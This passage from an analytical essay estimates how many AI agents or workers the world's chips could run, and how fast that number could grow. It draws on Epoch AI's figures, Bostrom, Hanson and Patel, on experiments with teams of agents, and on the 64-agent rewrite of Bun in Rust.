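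With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. One agent on a leading model therefore takes as much hardware as 11 to 58 DeepSeek agents. A company choosing between them would want to know how much more of the work the expensive agent gets right, which these counts don't measure.

The AgentPerf benchmark gives an idea of how many agents one chip can run at once. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it measures performance only once all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds. In NVIDIA's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, each agent had to receive at least 20 or 60 tokens a second. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives a figure of 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300. At that density, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, and the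 range for leading models would work out to between one and five agents per chip. By Epoch AI's count, the world had 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, enough to run about 86 million DeepSeek agents or roughly 1.5 to 8 million agents on leading models.

Figures like these depend heavily on the workload. On AgentPerf, a GB300 runs 41 times as many agents as Nvidia's older H200. On Epoch AI's index of inference performance, the advantage is only 8 times, for agents that each hold 262,000 tokens in the cache and take in about 1,000 new ones per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, reports these figures and adds that a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicts.

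Li and Bye's count is also a ceiling, because they assign all the hardware to running agents and none to training. Slow data centre construction could delay some of that hardware, and customers may not want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for only 4% to 8% of the total compute at today's prices. Prices are falling fast, though, and lower prices would let the same money buy more agents.

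### Trading numbers for speed

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. To write a token, a chip has to read the model from memory. When it runs hundreds of copies together, it reads the model once for all of them, but it must also read a separate cache for each, so each copy's next token takes longer.

Dean worked out two extremes, the most copies and the fastest copies, for a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 chips of a design that a leading company might have by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model takes up 5 terabytes, and after a reserve about 11 remain for caches, enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. For each copy to write one token, the chip must read all 16 terabytes of model and caches. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. To get the fastest copies, Dean spread the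 model over groups of ten chips and had each group serve only ten copies. This gives 1,000 copies in total, each writing 1,350 tokens a second.

The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but there are 440 times fewer of them. Total output therefore falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, and the company loses some 93% of its AI labour. This can still make sense for work whose steps must be done in order, where extra copies would have nothing to do.

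Dean also allowed each slow copy only 20,000 tokens of context. If each held the 262,000 tokens in Epoch AI's index, and the cache grew in proportion, a chip would have room for about 34 copies instead of Dean's 440. Newer models may store their context more compactly, which would recover some of the lost capacity.

Dean forecast that at the end of 2027 the leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals the thinking of 50 million people who never take a break. His quarterly projections are lower, at 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second. That is still 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025. In the forecast, these copies are superintelligent, and researchers have shrunk the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. A company whose models stayed at human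 level would also have to choose between running more copies and running them faster, but without such rapid shrinking it could run fewer copies at any given speed.

### From agents to AI workers

Li and Bye convert their number of agents into working hours. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye say they are comparing only hours, and an hour of an agent's time is not necessarily worth an hour of a person's.

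Token counts give a rough estimate of how many human workers one agent can match. At 20 tokens a second, the slower of the AgentPerf speeds, an agent writes 1.7 million tokens in 24 hours. That equals the output of seven people if measured by human thinking speed, but only that of a fifth of a worker to two workers if measured by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. If agents on leading models ran at this speed and used as many tokens per task as GPT-5, 33 to 171 million of them would amount to between 7 million and 370 million AI workers.

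Even that range applies only to tasks the agents can do, and it assumes that someone always has the next task ready. Suppose a person has to spend half an hour inspecting each agent's work every four hours. An agent running around the clock would then need three hours of human time a day, or 21 hours a week. If inspectors work 40 hours a week, 33 million agents would need about 17 million inspectors, and 171 million agents would need about 90 million. Without better reliability or automated checking, a shortage of inspectors could limit the number of agents well before a shortage of chips does.

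The estimates below count different chips at different dates, so some of the spread between them reflects how much hardware each includes.

| Method | Computing power counted | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | OpenAI in 2025, 10^25 operations a day | A worker needs 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 AI workers |
| Reused training chips (Davidson) | The chips that trained GPT-4 | Each copy writes 10 tokens a second | About 300,000 copies |
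| Reused training chips (Amodei) | Training clusters of about 2027 | Copies think 10 to 100 times faster than people | Millions of copies |
| Tokens, by thinking speed | OpenAI in 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens equal a day's work | About 80 million AI workers |
| Tokens, by finished task | OpenAI in 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day | 800,000 to 8 million tokens equal a day's work | 2.4 to 24 million AI workers |
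| Both token conversions combined (Epoch AI) | OpenAI in 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day | Either conversion could be right | 7 million AI workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Copies and speed (Dean) | 6% of the leading company's compute in late 2027 | Much smaller models and specialised chips | 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed |
| Chip memory, leading models (Li and Bye) | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | All the hardware runs agents | 33 to 171 million concurrent agents |
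| Chip memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Li and Bye) | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | A cheaper model is good enough | About 1.9 billion concurrent agents |

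## How fast the number of AI workers can grow

Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI in 2025 was far too small to change the whole economy, so the scenario depends on how fast that number can grow. Three quantities determine the growth:

W = C × f / k

W is the number of AI workers, C is the total computing power of the available chips, f is the share of that power used to run models rather than train them, and k is the computing power each worker needs. W doubles if C doubles or k halves.

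Raising f, the share of chips that run models, can't keep the workforce growing for long. OpenAI was already running models on about 44% of its chips in 2025. Using all of them this way would have multiplied its AI workforce by 2.3 and left none for training. Lasting growth has to come from more computing power or from AI workers that need less of it.

### Growth in computing power

H100-equivalents measure how much arithmetic chips can do. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips sold. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100s. On this measure, the world's computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data on chip production. Sales grew unusually fast early in that period.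 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that quarterly sales of new computing power grew at a rate of roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Running an agent takes memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch the model and the agent's cache for each new token. Epoch AI estimates that the bandwidth of the AI chips manufacturers ship has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, so the chips' capacity to run agents has been growing faster than the H100 count implies.

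Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 5.1, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li measured capacity with Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Most of the gap came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The ixbt article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the capacity for running agents but only half of the peak arithmetic.

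The industry probably won't repeat that year's growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity has to fall towards the same rate. If capacity in mid-2025 was one unit, it was 4.6 units a year later, so the industry had added 3.6. Adding 3.3 times as much the next year would mean 11.9 more units and a total of 16.5, which is 3.6 times the previous total. The year after that, the total would grow 3.4 times. Even this slower growth depends on new chips continuing to improve quickly, but Epoch AI expects the step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next design to multiply each chip's capacity by only about 2.2, far less than the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

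A separate model that Epoch AI published in May 2026 gives a similar long-run figure. It projects that the world's capacity to serve an AI model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year. This is the rate it assumes for arithmetic capacity, which grows more slowly than bandwidth and eventually becomes the scarcer resource. But arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year.

### The computing power each worker needs

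The most optimistic evidence about k comes from prices. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. According to Tom's Hardware in *The price of AI is crashing*, one of their measures is the cost of answering a multiple-choice question from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with a model that scores at least 81.25%.

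Other estimates also show prices falling, but at very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. An older Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It compared prices per token, which makes a model look cheap even if it needs many tokens to reach an answer.

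The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman put the fall at 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% a quarter two years later. At the first rate the price falls 75-fold in a year, and at the second less than 5-fold. Emberson and Roodman suggest that sellers can charge a premium while a new ability is scarce, until competition removes it. To the extent that this explains the early fall, profit margins are shrinking and the company needs as many chips for the task as before.

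Cheaper hardware explains another part. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, but that improvement already helps to increase C, so including it in k would count it twice. Dividing 13 by 1.49 suggests that the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen about 9-fold a year, or less if margins have shrunk too. This figure also comes from exam questions and puzzles. Developers can train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, and nobody has shown that a month of accounting work is getting cheaper at the same rate.

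The most advanced AI models may be using increasing amounts of computing power per task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives rewards for success, improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarises his argument, the better model writes more reasoning, calls more tools and takes more steps. Its owner pays for the training once but pays for the extra thinking on every task.

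Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a newer model could match an older one's score while writing much less. This answers the worry that any given ability will stay expensive, but Ord's main point still holds, because the newest abilities can still cost more than the newest abilities did a year ago. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required models that cost more to run.

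Giving each agent a longer memory could also take up a lot of hardware. In a May model, Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate about 6 billion tokens a second with the open model Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 25,000 tokens of context. At 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions easily reach, the same chips could generate only 500 million a second. That twelvefold drop would cancel about two years of growth at 3.4-fold a year.

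The fall in the price of AI applies to work that models could already do, so multiplying it by the growth in chips doesn't give the growth of the AI workforce as a whole. Suppose a company's best model can enter invoices, using one chip for each worker. A year later, another model can do the same work on a ninth of a chip, while the company's new best model can close the month's accounts but needs two chips. The same hardware can now run nine times as many invoice clerks as before, though the company may already have had enough of them, or half as many workers that can close the accounts.

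If AI reached human level across most work, though, owners could use every later efficiency gain to run more workers, because the scenario needs no ability beyond that level. If the price of human-level work fell in the same pattern as prices on the benchmarks, the number of workers a given budget buys would rise fastest in the first year or two after they arrived.

### Seven million workers after two years

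Suppose OpenAI's capacity starts at Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers in autumn 2025 and grows as fast as the world's capacity did in the latest year.

| What grows | Growth per year | AI workers in autumn 2027 | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw arithmetic | 2.6-fold | 47 million | Gains from faster and larger memory |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold | 148 million | The slowdown likely after the switch to Blackwell |

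If the number of AI workers grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 3.6-fold in the second, it reaches about 115 million. The starting point is uncertain, so all these figures are too. At 2.6-fold growth, Epoch AI's 90% interval becomes roughly 3 million to 2 billion.

Both rows also hold k constant, but changes in k could easily matter more than which row is used. If the computing power needed for GPT-5's tasks fell 9-fold in each of the two years, the 47 million would become about 3.8 billion, as many as there are human workers in the world. But these AI workers could do only what GPT-5 could do in 2025, and many of them would have no work. If OpenAI instead gave its AI workers harder tasks, and each worker's computing needs doubled every year, the 47 million would shrink to 12 million.

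Much of the new capacity seems to be going to heavier use. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing around 10-fold a year, far faster than the 3.4-fold growth Epoch AI projected for supply. This comparison is rough because the mix of large and small models producing those tokens is changing. The price of renting a chip for an hour also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak times.

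### The leading laboratories' share

A single laboratory's stock of chips can grow faster than the world's, but only until there are no more chips to take from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's stock therefore grew roughly 4-fold a year, while the world's grew about 3-fold.

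OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used an estimated 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The range is wide partly because buyers take months to install new chips, so nobody knows exactly how many were running. Google and Meta owned another third of the total, but perhaps half of that went to cloud customers or to systems that choose adverts and posts. Even with the laboratories at Google and Meta included, the five richest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

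If a group of laboratories starts with a share s of the world's computing power, and its stock grows by a factor of a each year while the world's grows by b, its share after t years is

s × (a/b)^t

Epoch AI works through a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI chips and increase their stock fourfold a year, while the world's stock grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. They would need every AI chip in the world after 5.6 years, or after 3.7 years if the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold a year. In practice their growth would slow sooner, since Google and Meta are unlikely to hand over all their chips.

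Once the laboratories use most of the world's chips, their stock of chips can grow only about as fast as the world's. Part of the current growth in frontier AI workers comes from moving existing chips to new users, so it is temporary. Some of these moves do not add to the total number of frontier AI workers. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which gives Anthropic more AI workers and xAI fewer.

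### What limits chip production

An AI chip consists of a processor made with the most advanced methods and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor output. They could get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Other buyers used little of the memory and packaging, so suppliers had to build new capacity to provide more.

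Epoch AI cites estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had the capacity to package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Sales of high-bandwidth memory also nearly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Total AI computing power could still triple in 2025 because each new chip was more powerful.

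Growth in computing power showed no sign of stopping by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest.

Larger expansions take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory would wait for new computing power at different levels of investment.

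| Investment by one laboratory | What it has to wait for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

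Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI argued that investors would want to see what one expansion earned before paying for another ten times its size, so longer waits would slow the growth of investment. If the trend at the time had continued, one laboratory would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030. With the delays, Epoch AI expected this around 2035, which implies that a laboratory's investment would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

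So far the slowdown has not arrived. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth in compute spending at 3-fold a year for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Some builders have also moved faster than Epoch AI expected. In 2025 it gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but it now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, well over twice as many as today's largest data centre. (The two dates may refer to different stages of construction.)

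A shortage of power is harder to solve with money. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that advance permits, government support or AI-assisted design could shorten the waits, but not enough to prevent a slowdown. If robots become able to build factories, that estimate could change.

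### How long the money can last

Spending may limit growth before factory capacity does. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these imply 2.5-fold annual growth (1.70 × 1.49), which matches the growth in sales of new computing power. If spending stopped growing, sales would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and growth in the total stock of computing power would gradually fall towards the same rate.

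Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and already took up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Another four years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. The laboratories' own pace of 4-fold growth a year would be even harder to sustain. If they already used most of the world's chips, keeping up that pace would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $19 trillion in 2030.

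Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically. The second premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, because the AI workforce would have to raise output a great deal before anyone could afford to keep multiplying it at this rate. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but $30 billion is still small next to $1 trillion.

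Current estimates put the turning point within a few years. In its dashboard, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI expects training costs and the size of the largest data centres to keep growing on trend through 2030. In its analysis of the laboratories' share, it expects them either to dominate the industry or to slow down in the next few years, and gives 2029 as a possible date for a slowdown. Both forecasts could be right, because even after its growth slows, a laboratory can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving them more of its chips, which would leave fewer for running AI workers.

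A slowdown in chips would not stop the AI workforce from growing. With constant spending, the number of workers of a fixed ability rises roughly as fast as the price per worker falls. Even at the slower rate Emberson and Roodman found for two-year-old abilities, that workforce would grow nearly 5-fold a year. But prices fell while laboratories were increasing their training spending by about 3.5-fold a year, and some of the cheap models probably exist only because of that spending. If chips became scarce, laboratories could run fewer experiments, and the improvements that make each worker cheaper might slow too.

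## Whether numbers and speed can replace higher intelligence

The third premise is that numbers, speed and easy copying make up for each AI worker thinking only about as well as a skilled person. The premise also complicates the definition of superintelligence, because a workforce that large and fast would already be superintelligent by one well-known definition.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

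In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described three ways in which a mind or a group of minds could greatly exceed human performance. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better.
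- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. It need not be any faster than a person.

*Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term by comparison with a typical human mind, which is a low bar. An ordinary accountant who thought a thousand times faster would qualify. An AI workforce would count as a collective superintelligence if its combined performance far exceeded that of any existing organisation across many general fields. By these definitions, "large AI workforces without superintelligence" is close to a contradiction, unless "superintelligence" means only the quality form.

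Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence more narrowly. It excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Numbers and speed are not interchangeable. The reading guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thought and worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group also needs work it can divide, and its members spend time communicating. A fast mind can therefore do nearly anything a comparable group can, as long as it tries as many different approaches as the group's members would.

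At 100 times human speed, a mind would get through a 40-year career in under five months. Each year's thinking could build on the year before, which a hundred people working side by side for five months can't manage. At 10,000 times, according to a passage in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. But it couldn't hurry anything outside itself. If a tenth of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, thinking 100 times faster speeds up the whole project by only

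1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2 times

Speed also costs labour on present-day chips. In Dean's example, running copies 30 times faster cut their total output by about 93%.

### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out in detail what numbers and speed might do without extra intelligence. In its scenario, engineers can scan a particular human brain and build a computer model, called an em (short for emulation), that sends the same signals in the same situations. An em has the memories, skills and habits of the original person. Nobody in the scenario understands brains well enough to improve them beyond a limited set of tweaks, and other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability.

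An employer can train one em and then make as many copies as there are jobs. Employers often copy whole teams that work well together. Most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who are about as exceptional as heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. But anyone with spare hardware can add workers, so wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Humans lose their jobs but live comfortably off their investments.

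Most ems don't last long. An em can split off a copy in the morning, give it one task and end it that evening. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but loses whatever the copy learned. The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, and managers run fast so they can oversee more workers. Ems that work for a few centuries of their own time become too set in their ways to compete with younger ones, and retire.

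Hanson estimates that this economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and partly on history. He writes in Angle Journal (2015) that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years recently. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 67 times faster with industry. Econlib (2008) quotes his earlier estimate that another jump of 60- to 250-fold would make the economy double in a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

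This growth comes from making workers in factories, which turn out ems as fast as they turn out machines, so labour no longer becomes scarce as machines accumulate. The speed of ems hardly affects growth, and he lists the belief that fast ems would greatly raise it among the common myths. He assumes that an em's running cost rises in proportion to its speed, so one fast em costs as much as many slow ones.

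The timing is much less certain than the mechanism, because it is extrapolated from only two past transitions. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) objects that everything depends on which people get copied. The critic argues that if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. The growth mechanism would still hold in that case, because it needs only workers that factories can make. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson later allowed that AI "in more alien forms" could make the economy double every few months or faster.

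A harder problem in applying his scenario to language models is that an em can do everything its original could, including learning a job by doing it. Today's models have large gaps in their abilities, and every copy of a model has the same gaps.

### What copying adds at equal ability

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar reasoning to the descendants of today's language models. He imagines a company where AI systems can do basically anything a person can and hold every job, from engineer to chief executive. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

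The company would save most of the time and money that firms now spend on training newcomers. If a human company doubles its staff every year, half its people are always in their first year, whereas a copied AI worker already knows everything the original knew. If the company spent $100 million teaching one model its business and then made a million copies, the training would cost $100 per copy. Patel therefore expects companies to give AI workers far more education than they could afford to give a person, such as a PhD in every relevant field.

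Companies could also copy their best worker exactly. Google could have a million equivalents of Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated engineers, instead of a million average programmers. It could send copies of an effective team to a thousand projects at once. Patel thinks whole firms could copy themselves too. Human firms are bad at this because a successful company can't easily reproduce its culture in a new one.

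Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports that others have filtered. Copies of an AI chief executive could take over from all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. They would all have the same aims, so Google wouldn't have to worry about managers who put their own interests first. (Patel concedes that shareholders would have a worse version of this problem, since the AI managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know almost nothing.)

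Patel's most speculative claim is that a central model could absorb what all the copies learn, either by reading written summaries or by having its internal numbers changed directly. A million copies would gather about 2,700 years of working experience every day. Much of that would be repetition, and the central model could also absorb the copies' mistakes. But even a crude version of this process would pass on experience faster than human professions do.

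### Why a million copies may be worth far fewer

A million copies of the same chief executive would share the same blind spots. Suppose an AI system answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time. If 101 agents made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would still be right only 60% of the time. On questions that each agent answers correctly only 40% of the time, a vote among agents with independent mistakes would lower accuracy to about 2%.

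Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent opinions that N partly similar ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred to about nine, and a million to about ten.

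The difference between a million average engineers and one outstanding scientist matters most for problems that need a new idea. If each engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a million of them working independently have a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. But if the solution depends on a concept that no average engineer would form, their chance is zero however many there are. A million copies of an average engineer would be at a further disadvantage, because a million different engineers would include some extraordinary ones. Copying the outstanding scientist instead would solve this, but somebody must first have an AI system that good.

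Somebody also has to find the right answer among a million attempts. This is easy when a computer can check a proof or test a program. But when recognising a good idea takes nearly as much talent as having it, the workforce may produce the right answer and fail to recognise it.

History gives some reason to doubt that having more people leads to more great discoveries. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter points out that Europe had Newton when its population was less than a sixth of today's. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so the total number of advances hardly changed as the number of scientists grew. The commenter's explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers, so most discoveries go unnoticed.

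Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. One physicist who makes this argument worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) and says every experiment had to be far more complicated than the one before. The physicist also asks whether anyone believes that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep up its current rate of discovery. Hanson suggests on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the loss of easy discoveries may also explain why a larger economy has not innovated faster.

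How much an AI workforce would help depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is limited attention, AI workers who read everything and pool what they learn could largely solve it. If easy discoveries have run out, AI workers would face the same increasingly hard problems as people. Adding more workers would still help, up to what the economist Philip Trammell calls the parallelization limit, the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at once with present tools.

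### Experiments with teams of agents

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* excerpted Patel's essay in January 2025. Researchers have since tested teams of agents directly.

The results vary widely with the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, whose agents worked independently, under a coordinator, as equals, or in a mix of these ways. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from three families and standardising the tools, instructions and compute. The teams' performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial reasoning that agents could split into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning where each step depended on the last. If a single agent scored 40%, a team would score about 72% in the first case and 12% in the second.

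Teams with no central check tended to pass on more errors, and coordination overhead seemed to hurt performance on tasks that needed many tools. Teams also helped less once a single agent was good at the task. This counts against the third premise, because it implies that better models gain less from working in teams.

Models can also be too weak for teamwork. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the same model work one after another. The team helped only if the model was capable enough, and the best number of agents depended on the kind of task. Adding too many made results worse. Li and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the effort of coordination, since the growing length of the text did not fully explain it. They found a similar pattern when agents debated each other.

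Even when a team of agents outperforms a single agent, it may do so only because it did more thinking in total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), cited in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), compares single agents with teams on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. The single agents did better when both had the same budget of thinking tokens. An owner with a fixed number of chips would then get more from one agent that thinks for longer than from a team.

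*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a method for predicting whether more agents will help. The title refers to the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their team grows. The method uses a small trial to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, based on how varied their answers are and how often they are right or wrong together. If β, one of the method's two parameters, is close to zero, the team soon reaches a ceiling as it grows, as in the formula above, but if β is positive, each new agent still adds something. Developers can use the same measure to see whether mixing different models or changing which agents communicate with each other makes a team less repetitive.

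Most of these experiments used tasks that one agent could attempt alone, so they don't show how well a team would do on projects too large for any single agent. An AI workforce would matter most on those projects.

### How 64 agents rewrote Bun

A project of that size took place in 2026. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and errors in handling memory kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors automatically, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it and could not improve the program in the meantime.

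AI agents did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes the steps:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how to translate each pattern in the code, and Claude wrote the results up as a 600-line guide.
2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, and separate sessions criticised the result.
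3. Sumner set the agents to work on all the files in parallel. Within about two minutes they were undoing each other's changes, so he had Claude ban the commands responsible. He then split 64 agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the project.
4. The agents translated everything in about two days, with two reviews of each change.
5. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in about 12 hours. They spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass.

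Three engineers working about 250 days each would do about 750 days of work. Finishing that in 11 days would take 68 people, so each of the 64 agents did roughly one person's work. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 920,000 for each day of human work replaced. That is near the bottom of the range of 800,000 to 8 million that METR's software tasks imply. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the project cost about $165,000, or $220 per day of human work. The comparisons with human work all depend on Sumner's guess about the three engineers.

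Sumner wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and having Claude change the process to fix them. Anthropic (2026) reports that every existing test passed before the new version replaced the old one, and that 19 faults appeared afterwards, all since fixed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story because it bought Bun in December 2025, as Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, and sells the model that did the work.

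The project suited a large team unusually well. Anthropic points out that agents could translate thousands of files separately, that the old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and that the tests showed whether it did. The agents also had a simple form of Patel's shared learning. When they kept making the same mistake, someone could add a rule to the guide, and every later agent followed it. The roughly one thousand agents that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had similar advantages, because mathematicians had already proved the theorem and a computer could check each step.

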